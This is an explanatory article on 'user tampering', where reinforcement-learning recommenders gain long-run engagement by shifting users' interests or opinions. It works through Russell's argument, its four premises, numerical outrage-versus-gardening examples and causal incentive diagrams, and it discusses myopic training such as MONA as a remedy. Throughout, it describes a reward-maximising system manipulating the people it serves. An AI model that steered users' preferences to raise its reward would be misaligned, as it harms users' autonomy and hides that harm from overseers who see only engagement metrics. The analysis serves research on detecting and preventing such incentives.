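# User tampering by reinforcement-learning recommender systems

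## How recommenders learn from engagement

A recommender is a system that chooses which items, such as posts, videos, songs or articles, to show each user. Companies usually judge it by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Over a long enough period, a recommender can increase a user's engagement either by serving the interests they already have or by steering them towards interests and opinions that yield more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called this steering "user tampering". They defined it causally and produced it in a simulation, following up a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The incentive to tamper could exist without a learning algorithm acting on it, and an algorithm could act on it without changing users much or harming them, so the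 incentive, the algorithm's behaviour and the effect on users each need separate evidence.

All of them depend on how a recommender gets from one click to its next recommendation.

### One request, step by step

When someone opens a social media app, it has about a second to choose what to show from perhaps millions of posts. Early feeds put the newest post first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains that platforms gave this up because, as they grew, the feeds filled with spam and posts from the most frequent posters. Developers then wrote rules by hand, such as "if Nicole likes video, show her video first", but these rules were based on their guesses about what people enjoy. Every major platform now relies on machine learning instead.

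*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray) describes the resulting pipeline, which is much the same at every company that has made its design public. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then cuts the remainder to about 500 candidates that Alice might like, some from accounts she follows and some from elsewhere. For each candidate, a larger and slower model predicts the probability that Alice will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula combines these probabilities into a single score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. A last pass reorders the top of the list for variety, so that Alice does not get ten posts in a row about the same story. The set of items that reaches her screen is called a slate.

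The formula is mostly a weighted sum. With invented weights, it might be:

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) − 50 × P(hide)

Suppose a recommender scores posts for Alice with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and −50 for hiding the post. Its model gives a football clip an 8% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance that she hides it, so the clip scores 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.13. An argumentative political post has a 3% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a comment and a 0.4% chance that she hides it, so it scores 0.03 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.23 and ranks above the clip. Real formulas have many more terms. The feed code that X (2026) published covers fifteen predicted actions, with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting. Real formulas usually also include terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for low-quality news.

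Companies care about revenue and whether users come back next year, but their recommenders learn from engagement because it is easier to measure. Arvind Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nobody has a good way to measure what showing one post at one moment contributes to those longer-term goals. Engagement depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, so every post the user opens or scrolls past supplies feedback at once. The resulting predictions are not very good. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks these systems are powerful in the aggregate. They are imprecise about any one person, but good at finding posts that will appeal to a great many people and at matching niche posts to users who may be receptive to them.

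### Learning from clicks

The models that make these predictions are trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples whose answers are known. Each example is an entry in the platform's log that records the user, the post, the time of day, and whether the user liked the post. Training adjusts the model only to make its probabilities match the log as closely as possible. The model estimates how people similar to Alice responded to posts similar to this one. In the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day for four years on twenty-second videos, and skips half of them, generates more than half a million records.

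However, a log covers only what some earlier system showed. If nobody like Alice ever got a post about beekeeping, the log gives little evidence of whether she would enjoy one. A contextual bandit deals with this by experimenting. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to spend money on each to find out which pays best. "Contextual" means that the algorithm has information about the user and the items before each choice.

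Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built a contextual bandit to recommend news articles and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the visitor and of every available article, shows one article, and gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It gets no feedback on the articles it didn't show, so it has to balance showing the article with the best record against trying one whose click rate is uncertain. It adds a bonus to each article's estimated click rate, larger where it has less data, and shows the article with the highest total. On a log of more than 33 million events, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored differences between visitors.

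Li and colleagues aim for the most clicks "in the long run", but the long-run gain comes from the algorithm's estimates improving with practice. Apart from the information it yields, each choice earns credit only for the click that immediately follows, because a bandit model assumes that showing an article doesn't affect the conditions for the next choice. Their method of testing on old logs also requires that visits be independent of one another. That is a fair assumption when the visits come from different people, but a much weaker one when the same person opens the app every morning.

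In reinforcement learning, a recommendation may alter the circumstances of the next one, and training credits it with later responses as well as the immediate one. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) make the commercial case for this in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a paper from Google and YouTube. They argue that a recommender could accept less engagement now in return for more later, for instance by probing a user's interests. They also reported that practical recommenders at the time were largely myopic, crediting a recommendation only with the immediate response to it. In their design, the existing pipeline of candidates, scoring and sorting can stay much as it was, but each item's score becomes an estimate of its long-run value.

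### The Markov decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, an engineer first has to express the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard form with five parts. Kasirzadeh and Evans define these parts for a media recommender, drawing on Afsar, Crump and Far's 2021 survey, *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*.

- The state, s, is what the recommender has on record about the user when it makes a choice. One common form is a table of recent clicks by category. With three categories (politics, sport, cooking) and three time windows (the last hour, six hours, day), Alice's state is nine numbers.
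- The action, a, is the item or the slate of items that the recommender shows.
- The reward, r, is a number that measures success, typically 1 for a click and 0 for none.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), is the probability that showing a in state s leads to the new state s′. If Alice clicks a cooking video, her cooking counts go up by one, and if she ignores it they do not, so this function largely amounts to her chances of clicking.
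- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

"Markov" refers to a condition on the state: it must contain everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. A click thirty steps away therefore has a weight of γ³⁰. If γ = 0 that weight is zero, as is the weight of everything after the present click, and the recommender is myopic. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ = 0.999 for simulated users who each receive thirty recommendations. At that value a click thirty steps away is worth 0.97 of a click now, so the recommender's horizon, the stretch of future that counts in favour of a recommendation,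 takes in the whole session almost undiminished.

Suppose an app can show Alice either a football clip that she has a 30% chance of clicking or a cooking video that she has a 10% chance of clicking. Showing the cooking video reduces expected clicks by 0.2 now. But suppose the app would learn enough from her response to choose better items afterwards, raising her chance of clicking each of the next thirty from 30% to 32%. That would add 0.6 expected clicks, more than making up for the initial loss.

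| γ | Weight of a click 30 steps away | Present value of the later gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | football |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.17 clicks | football |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.59 clicks | cooking |

Over a long horizon, an improvement of two percentage points is enough to reverse the choice, even though it is too small to notice in a single session. Even a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is too low for this to happen.

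The recommender has to estimate these long-run figures, and Q-learning is a way to do so by trial and error. For each state s and action a, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking a in s and choosing as well as possible from then on. After every recommendation it updates the estimate by the rule Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where α is a small step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the best value in the new state is 6.5, γ is 0.999 and α is 0.1. If Alice clicks (r = 1), the estimate rises to about 5.25. If she does not (r = 0), it still rises, to about 5.15, because the recommendation led to a state from which many clicks usually follow. Over many rounds, these updates pass credit for later clicks back, one step at a time, to the recommendations that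 led to them.

The table of Q-values soon becomes unmanageably large. Suppose a recommender picks from three sources thirty times in a row, and its state counts how many items from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. Even this toy problem has nearly two million states. Recommending slates makes the problem worse, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick ten items out of 500. Ie and colleagues avoid this by calculating the value of a slate from the values of its individual items, under some assumptions about how people pick from a list. For large state spaces, the usual solution is deep Q-learning, which estimates Q with a neural network instead of a table.

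Plain Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a Markov decision process if it tries every action in every state often enough, but deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, has no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore used plain Q-learning in their simulation. They wanted to know whether tampering would increase reward, and a deep learner might have settled on a harmless policy even where a tampering one earned more.

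### Behaviour and user state

Alice's nine numbers describe only what she clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this by comparing her with Bob, another student who has just joined the platform. Both received the same three articles about student politics and clicked all three, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, so a policy that works from those records has no basis for treating them differently. But if the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to open it.

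Alice and Bob differ in their user state, written θ, which consists of a person's interests, opinions and beliefs. It affects what the person clicks, but the recommender cannot observe it directly. More data helps, because their records differ once Bob has ignored the federal story and Alice has read it. Ie and colleagues similarly treat a summary of past behaviour as a way to capture some aspects of a hidden state.

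Counts of clicks per category are an imperfect summary because they leave out the order of events, which may carry information about θ. The guarantee for Q-learning assumes a state that omits nothing relevant, so strictly it does not cover a recommender that relies on these counts.

A change in the record is also ambiguous. Suppose Alice starts clicking on cooking videos after a week in which her feed was full of them. The system may have detected an interest she always had, or the videos may have given her the interest. The clicks and rewards would be the same either way, so the sum of rewards that the recommender maximizes does not distinguish between the two cases.

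## The argument that long-run engagement rewards changing the user

If clicks look the same whether a recommender found an interest or created it, then creating interests may be a way to get more clicks. The best-known version of this argument is in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wrote that social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items they present. He argued that the way to do this is to change the user's preferences "so that they become more predictable", not just to present items the user already likes to click on. A platform can show predictable users items they are likely to click, which brings in more revenue. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so on this account the algorithm gets more clicks by making people more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence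 of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

Russell has restated the claim several times since, in different terms. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to maximize click-through is to feed people a chain of content that changes them into "somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking". In his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, he returned to predictability and described "a long-term process of behavior change". He also called the algorithms "entirely neutral", because the pursuit of predictable users would lead to polarization even if nobody had written a political leaning into the code. The testimony appears in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), a page from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley. His most general version, in *If We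 Succeed* (2022), does not mention social media, but he worries there that a machine built to satisfy a person's preferences might gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Russell supports some parts of this argument better than others. In his testimony, he bases the link between extreme views and predictability on "common sense". For the manipulation itself, he cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote. Its experiments used simulated users, and it says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes the passage from *Human Compatible* and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that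 existing systems do.

### The four premises

The passage gets from clicks to fascism in a few sentences. Taken apart, the argument depends on four premises:

- Influence: recommendations change the user state.
- Payoff: some changed users yield more engagement than they would have yielded unchanged, by enough to repay what the change costs.
- Credit: training rewards a recommendation for engagement that comes later.
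- Discovery: the learner can find the strategy from its data.

The argument requires only a weak form of influence. The effect must be causal and last until some later recommendation, but it can be small, since a heavy user sees hundreds of items a day and small effects add up. It can also be benign. Russell told the World Economic Forum that just reading the Financial Times changes your preferences. Freitas-Groff objects that changing what people want is different from telling them something. If a recommender introduces a viewer to a new YouTube channel, it may gain many clicks on later videos, though the viewer has only learned that the channel exists. The distinction matters for whether "manipulation" is the right word, but the reward rises in both cases.

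For the payoff premise to hold, users must differ in how much engagement they can yield. Carroll and colleagues suggest that they would, because more content may be available for some preferences than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The system must also be able to move users to the more engaging state, and the extra clicks must make up for those lost on the way there. Freitas-Groff mainly doubts this premise. He expects any gain from changing people to be indistinguishable from noise, and small compared with the gain from showing them what they would click today.

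Russell's original wording leaves out the credit premise. He defines click-through in terms of the items on the screen now, and a system that maximizes the next click gains nothing by changing a user to get more clicks later. Any clicks it gave up today would count against today's recommendation, while the clicks it gained next week would count only for next week's. Changing the user is therefore "the solution" only if the objective adds up clicks over time. Russell's later versions do include time, since they describe a chain of content and a long-term process, and Kasirzadeh and Evans read his concern as specific to reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and add that even a myopic recommender can influence users in undesirable ways. That influence, though, is a side effect that earned the recommendation no extra credit.

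Influence, payoff and credit together make steering the better policy, but the learner still has to find it. It can do so without any concept of a mind or an opinion, because Q-learning credits the recommendations that preceded a click regardless of why they worked. Russell claims more than the argument requires when he compares the algorithm to "any rational entity". The learner does need data in which some steering, or something close to it, has already happened. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that steering is hard to learn if each recommendation barely moves the user, because a noticeable shift then takes a great many recommendations and reinforcement learning has trouble with long horizons.

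None of the four premises is about harm, so someone could accept all of them and still think a particular user was better off for having changed.

### Predictable users and users who click

Russell's restatements alternate between two claims, that the recommender gains because a changed user is easier to predict and that it gains because a changed user clicks more. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes both claims within a few lines. It says that a recommender trained to maximize engagement has an incentive to change preferences, and then, citing Russell, that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. These incentives can conflict, because a change that makes a user more predictable can also make them click less.

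Suppose Carol clicks 2% of the items she sees and Dave clicks 60%, regardless of content. A system that always predicts "no click" for Carol will be right 98% of the time. Its best guess for Dave is "click", which is right only 60% of the time. Over ten items, though, Carol yields 0.2 expected clicks and Dave yields 6. A system rewarded for accurate predictions would therefore do better with users like Carol, while one rewarded for engagement would do better with users like Dave.

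It is also hard to find a system that fits the predictability version. Platforms train their click models to be accurate on logs of past behaviour, which the models cannot change. The incentive Russell describes would arise only if a company rewarded a system for accurately predicting the behaviour of people whom the system was influencing.

The link he draws is partly right, because predictability helps a recommender when it concerns *which* items a user will click. Suppose a feed is split evenly between gardening and outrage, and two users each click half of it. Erin clicks half of the gardening items and half of the outrage items, while Frank clicks every outrage item and no gardening. The recommender can get five clicks out of ten from Erin, whatever it shows her, and ten out of ten from Frank once it has learned his taste. Frank is more predictable than Erin, but he is more profitable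 because there is something he always clicks. If he reliably ignored everything, he would be just as predictable and would produce no clicks. The click-rate version covers Frank's case without a separate appeal to predictability, and it is the version that an engagement reward supports.

### Gardening and outrage

A small example shows how changing the user can increase long-run engagement. A user clicks gardening items with probability 0.5 and outrage items with probability 0.3. Each outrage item the recommender shows raises the probability of clicking outrage items by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9, whether or not the user clicks it. Showing gardening items changes neither probability.

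| Item | Chance of a click on outrage | Total clicks, outrage only | Total clicks, gardening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

After two or three items, showing only outrage is 0.3 clicks behind showing only gardening, because the recommender gives up clicks early on to change the user. The totals are equal after five items, and outrage is ahead from the sixth. From the seventh onwards, each outrage item earns 0.4 more clicks than a gardening item would. Over ten items, no mixture of the two earns more clicks than outrage alone, because including a gardening item only delays the rise in clicks on outrage items.

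A recommender that looks four items ahead should therefore show gardening, and one that looks ten ahead should show outrage. Discounting has a similar effect, and over the same ten items outrage has the higher discounted return once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.71.

By the end the user likes gardening as much as before and would still click half of any gardening items shown, but no longer sees any. The totals count only clicks, so they don't reflect this. As Carroll and colleagues put it, standard engagement metrics assign no value to a preference shift, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well if the user stayed engaged.

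Over the same ten items, the user becomes harder to predict and then easier. When the probability of a click on outrage is 0.3, a guess of "no click" is right 70% of the time. When the probability reaches 0.5, the best guess is right only half the time, and its accuracy later rises to 90%. A system rewarded for predicting this user could have done as well by pushing the probability down to 0.1, where "no click" is also right 90% of the time, but it would have lost nearly all its clicks on outrage.

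### Making each premise fail

Changing one assumption at a time is enough to make gardening the recommender's choice again.

| What changes | Ten outrage items | Ten gardening items | What the recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 | 5.0 | outrage |
| Influence fails: the outrage probability stays at 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | gardening |
| Payoff fails: the outrage probability stops rising at 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | gardening |
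| Credit fails: only the next click counts | 6.9 | 5.0 | gardening |
| Discovery fails: the data contain no long run of outrage | 6.9 | 5.0 | gardening |

Steering users gains no extra clicks if influence or payoff fails. The extra 1.9 clicks are still available if credit or discovery fails, but the recommender doesn't get them. A company could then bring the problem back by lengthening the horizon or gathering more varied data, even if its users stayed the same.

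A feed full of outrage doesn't show that the recommender influenced the user. If the user had clicked outrage items with probability 0.9 from the start, the recommender would have shown nothing else and collected nine clicks on average, without any steering. An outsider looking at the tenth item couldn't tell this user from one who had been steered.

The payoff premise can also fail partly. In the table it fails because the user never comes to prefer outrage to gardening, so the initial loss of 0.3 clicks is permanent. If the ceiling stays at 0.9 but each outrage item adds only 0.02, steering takes 21 items to make up the lost clicks, and at 0.002 per item it takes 201. A slow effect can therefore still increase total clicks, but only if the recommender's horizon is long enough to include the gain. In that time a real user might well get bored or leave, and the example allows for neither.

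Without credit for later clicks, the recommender shows gardening at every step, because the user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on it and only a 0.3 chance of clicking on outrage. It has no incentive to create a taste for outrage, but it would serve one that something else had caused. If three outrage items reached the user by accident, the probability of a click on outrage would be 0.6, and the recommender would switch to outrage and stay there.

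Whether the learner discovers that changing the user raises engagement depends on what it has tried. Suppose it shows gardening by default and explores by showing an outrage item at random one time in ten. Outrage doesn't beat gardening on a single item until a user's fourth outrage item, and only about 1.3% of ten-item sessions contain at least four. Averaged over the whole log, outrage would look less engaging than gardening. The log contains evidence that outrage eventually gets more engagement, but the learner can find it only if its record of each user separates those on their fourth outrage item from those on their first, and if it has enough sessions to be sure of the difference. This example doesn't show whether the recommenders that companies run could do this.

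### Why the examples are usually political

Political content is a convenient illustration because people already have reasons to believe the first two premises about it, and because polarizing voters is more alarming than changing their taste in gardening. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it for their simulation partly because studies of social media had found that exposure to the opposing side can polarize people. It also seems plausible that polarizing users would increase engagement, if strong partisans click more than people with weaker views. Recommenders have plenty of polarizing material to show, too. Russell told the World Economic Forum that clickbait and disinformation industries had sprung up around the algorithms' ability to change people.

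In politics, ordinary click-chasing is also easy to mistake for steering users. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports a study finding that X's "For You" algorithm treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills feeds accordingly. That could happen even if the algorithm optimized only for immediate engagement, as long as outrage draws more responses. To separate the two explanations, a reply under *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* asked whether training would choose a model that showed less extreme content if such content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would not, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If that is right, a feed full of extreme politics is weak evidence for Russell's mechanism, even where the content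 does polarize people.

The argument does not depend on politics. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* gives the example of a music service whose user listens to Band A and has never played Band C. The recommender has learned from other users that Band C's listeners have the highest listen rate on the platform, so it may start recommending Band C to turn this user into one of them. The user may end up liking Band C. The argument does not depend on outrage either. If the labels in the gardening example are swapped, so that outrage holds steady at 0.5 and gardening starts at 0.3 and climbs, the same recommender will use its first few items to shift the user's preference from outrage to gardening.

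## The causal diagram of a recommender and its user

The gardening and outrage example fixed every probability in advance, so its clicks were easy to add up. Nobody has those probabilities for a real platform, but a causal influence diagram does not need them. It records only which things can affect which others. An analyst can then check whether an agent, meaning whatever makes the decisions, could gain by influencing a particular thing. Kasirzadeh and Evans use such a diagram to turn Russell's warning into a definition that applies to many recommenders, regardless of the algorithms they run.

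### Nodes and arrows

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain these diagrams with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. A diagram of his problem has three types of node. A square stands for a decision, here whether to turn on the sprinkler. A diamond stands for utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximize, here how green the grass gets. Circles, called structural nodes, stand for everything else, such as the weather, the forecast and the arrival of the newspaper.

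A solid arrow runs from a cause to whatever it can affect, so the weather and the sprinkler each have one to the grass. A dashed arrow runs to a decision from something the agent can observe when making it. Mr Jones reads the forecast before he goes outside, so a dashed arrow goes from the forecast to the sprinkler. The arrows cannot form a loop, so if two things affect each other over time, as a feed and its reader do, each gets a separate node for every moment.

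A solid arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Leaving an arrow out is a much stronger claim. For example, omitting the arrow from the sprinkler to the weather means that watering has no effect at all on the weather.

### The recommender's records alone

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with the diagram an engineer would get by copying the Markov decision process. For recommendation number x, S(x) is the recommender's record of the user just before the recommendation, A(x) is the item it shows, and R(x) is the reward. The new record, S(x+1), depends on the old record and the item. The reward depends on both records, because comparing them shows whether the number of clicks has gone up.

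They call this diagram naive, and the example of Alice and Bob shows why. In the diagram, only a user's record and the item affect whether the user clicks. Alice and Bob have identical records, so the diagram implies that they are equally likely to click on the next item, whatever it is. But Alice is interested in politics and Bob is not, and the diagram has no node for that interest.

### Adding the user state

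The diagram is missing a node for the user's state at step x, θ(x). This node needs an arrow to S(x+1), because the user's interests affect their clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also draw an arrow from A(x) to θ(x+1), since what people read may change their interests.

| Arrow | What it allows for | In the naive diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| S(x) to A(x), dashed | the recommender has its record of the user when it picks an item | yes |
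| S(x) to S(x+1) | the new record builds on the old one | yes |
| A(x) to S(x+1) | the chance of a click depends on the item | yes |
| S(x) and S(x+1) to R(x) | the reward is the change in recorded clicks | yes |
| θ(x) to S(x+1) | the chance of a click depends on the user's interests | no |
| A(x) to θ(x+1) | the item may change the user's interests | no |
| θ(x) to θ(x+1) | interests carry over from one item to the next | no |

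The diagram does not model how an item changes a user, and it allows θ to depend on any number of earlier steps. The variable θ is called "exogenous", which in causal modelling usually means that nothing in the model affects it. Here it means only that θ lies outside the Markov decision process, because the recommendations do affect it.

The diagram changes slightly under other designs, such as one where a company rewards both clicks and time spent on an article but records only the clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also draw this version, adding a node for what the recommender observes after each item and a second hidden variable for how the user tends to respond. The arrows into and out of the original θ stay the same.

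### Two routes to a reward

In the finished diagram, an item can affect rewards by more than one route. In the obvious route, A(x) → S(x+1) → R(x), the recommender shows an item, the user clicks it, and the reward goes up. An item can also affect later rewards because the recommender uses the recorded response to choose the next item, so showing Alice a cooking video she probably won't click could still be worthwhile. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the routes that pass only through recorded states as intended and safe, since the designers want the recommender to produce records full of clicks.

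The worrying route is

A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1).

Suppose item x is the first outrage post shown to the user from the gardening example. It raises the chance that this user will click an outrage post from 0.3 to 0.4, which is a change in θ(x+1). If item x+1 is another outrage post, the user is more likely to click it, so S(x+2) is more likely to record a click, and the expected value of R(x+1) is 0.1 higher than it would have been. Longer causal paths run through several user states, so item x can still affect rewards many steps later.

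The change in the user cannot affect R(x), because the user's response to item x comes from θ(x), the state they were in when they saw it.

### Incentives and goals

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others, provides the tools for analysing these routes. Kasirzadeh and Evans take two concepts from it. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome if it can do so and doing so would increase its expected reward. As Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term, a variable has an instrumental control incentive if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

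Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, but no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. He does have one on the grass, because he can affect it and it matters to him. In the recommender's diagram, the worrying path from recommendation to reward passes through the user state, θ(x+1), so there is an instrumental control incentive on that state. Changing the user state becomes an instrumental goal if some particular change, such as a stronger taste for outrage, would raise expected reward.

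Under their Definition 1, user tampering is "learnable" for a reinforcement-learning media recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user state at some step.

The definition of "learnable" is weaker than the word suggests. It requires the premises of influence, payoff and credit but not discovery, because it doesn't refer to the recommender's data or to how the recommender explores. Kasirzadeh and Evans expect that an advanced learner would probably find the strategy, but they also say that learnability is necessary for tampering and not sufficient. Their Definition 2 separately covers whether the policy a recommender has learned actually exploits its influence on users.

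### A recommender that counts only the next click

A myopic recommender chooses item x to maximize R(x) alone. The arrows in the diagram stay the same, but R(x+1) and later rewards are no longer utility nodes. The user state θ(x+1) still affects R(x+1) through the record S(x+2), but it no longer affects any reward the recommender maximizes, so the instrumental control incentive disappears.

The earlier state, θ(x), affects R(x), but item x comes too late to change θ(x). A myopic recommender therefore can't change its user's present tastes, just as Mr Jones can't change the weather.

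Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a general version of this result in *MONA* (2025). Their training method rewards an agent only for its current step, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive on every later state and reward, while their method limits that incentive to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The result concerns what training rewards, and a policy can also have effects that training didn't reward. They add that an agent trained this way may still behave in ways that work over long periods, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

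The result also depends on what counts as one step. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) diagrams a recommender that chooses which posts to show only once, to maximize clicks over a period of time. The posts can change the user's opinions during that period, and the changed opinions affect the clicks, so the incentive to change opinions is present even with a single decision.

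A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example. A recommender picks a sequence of five posts, and the user sees a link to the next one at the bottom of each. If the next post is about cats, the user clicks with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. The user clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after it. Five cat posts yield 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts yield 2. A system that picks the whole sequence at once and counts its total clicks should choose pandas, although it never looks beyond the current decision. The incentive disappears only if the reward is complete before the recommendation can change the user's state.

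### What a path proves

Carey and colleagues state a theorem, also found in *Agent Incentives*, that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

A causal diagram doesn't specify probabilities, so many different models can fit it. The diagram admits an incentive if at least one of those models has it. If there is no path, none of them does. If there is a path, at least one does, and the proof constructs such a model by having each variable on the path copy the one before it. A path doesn't show that any other model has the incentive, including the one that describes a real platform's users.

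Once the model is fixed, the formal definition asks for more than a path. Everitt and colleagues explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. The variable has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy makes a difference to utility. In symbols, with U for total reward under an optimal policy, the condition is

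E[U with θ as it would be under a different decision] ≠ E[U].

For a recommender, one copy determines which item appears on the screen and the other determines what effect the item has on the user. The table applies this test to four versions of the ten-item example, all of which fit the same diagram. In each version, the recommender shows the feed that earns the most clicks, which is either all outrage or all gardening. The fourth column gives the clicks that feed would have earned if the user's tastes had developed as they would have under the other feed.

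| How the user responds | Best feed | Clicks | Clicks with the other feed's effect on the user | Incentive on the user state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each outrage item raises the chance of a click on outrage by 0.1, from 0.3 up to 0.9 | outrage | 6.9 | 3.0 | yes |
| The same, but the chance stops rising at 0.5 | gardening | 5.0 | 5.0 | no |
| No item changes the user | gardening | 5.0 | 5.0 | no |
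| Outrage stays at 0.3, and each outrage item lowers the chance of a click on gardening by 0.02 | gardening | 5.0 | 4.1 | yes |

In the last version, the formal definition finds an incentive on the user state, even though the recommender gets the most clicks by leaving the user alone and not damaging an existing taste for gardening. The condition only requires its two sides to be unequal, so it doesn't show which way the recommender would push the user, or whether it would push at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans's notion of an instrumental goal is better on this point because it refers to a particular influence that increases reward.

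The test for a path also doesn't measure how large the influence is. The first version would still pass if each outrage item raised the probability by only 0.0001, even though the recommender would then do best over ten items by showing gardening. Everitt and colleagues list quantifying an agent's degree of influence as future work.

The definition also requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adapts Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender into an example with two optimal policies. The user will watch anything that matches their current preference or is addictive. The recommender can infer the preference, so it can get the maximum watch time either by matching it or by showing addictive content. Suppose the addictive content works by creating a craving. A recommender that relies on this content would lose watch time if the craving went away,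 but one that matches preferences would lose nothing. Since one optimal policy doesn't need the craving, the recommender has no incentive to create it under the formal definition. A missing incentive in this sense means only that the recommender can do equally well without steering. It could still learn the addictive policy, because both policies earn the same reward.

### Recommenders that act more than once

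The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram makes a new decision for every item. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the theorem anyway.

One approach is to treat the whole policy as a single decision made before the first item, as in the table above, which compares complete feeds of ten items. This works when there is only one agent, but we can no longer tell which of the ten recommendations the incentive belongs to.

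The other is to analyse one recommendation at a time and assume a fixed policy for the later ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) assumes the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. The choice of later policy can determine whether there is an incentive on the user state, even when the user and the diagram stay the same. In the original example, where outrage can rise to 0.9, if the last nine of the ten items will all be outrage, the best first item is also outrage, for a total of 6.9 clicks. If that first item appeared on the screen without affecting the user, the total would be 6.3, so there is an incentive on the user state, worth 0.6 clicks. If the last nine items will all be gardening, the best first item is gardening, for a total of 5.0. That total does not depend on how an outrage item would have affected the user's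 taste for outrage, so there is no incentive on the user state.

Steering therefore helps the recommender only if later recommendations take advantage of it. A recommender that favours gardening gains nothing from showing a single outrage item unless it also changes what it shows afterwards. Treating the later policy as fixed is reasonable once a company has stopped training the recommender and deployed it, but less reasonable during training, when the early and late choices change together.

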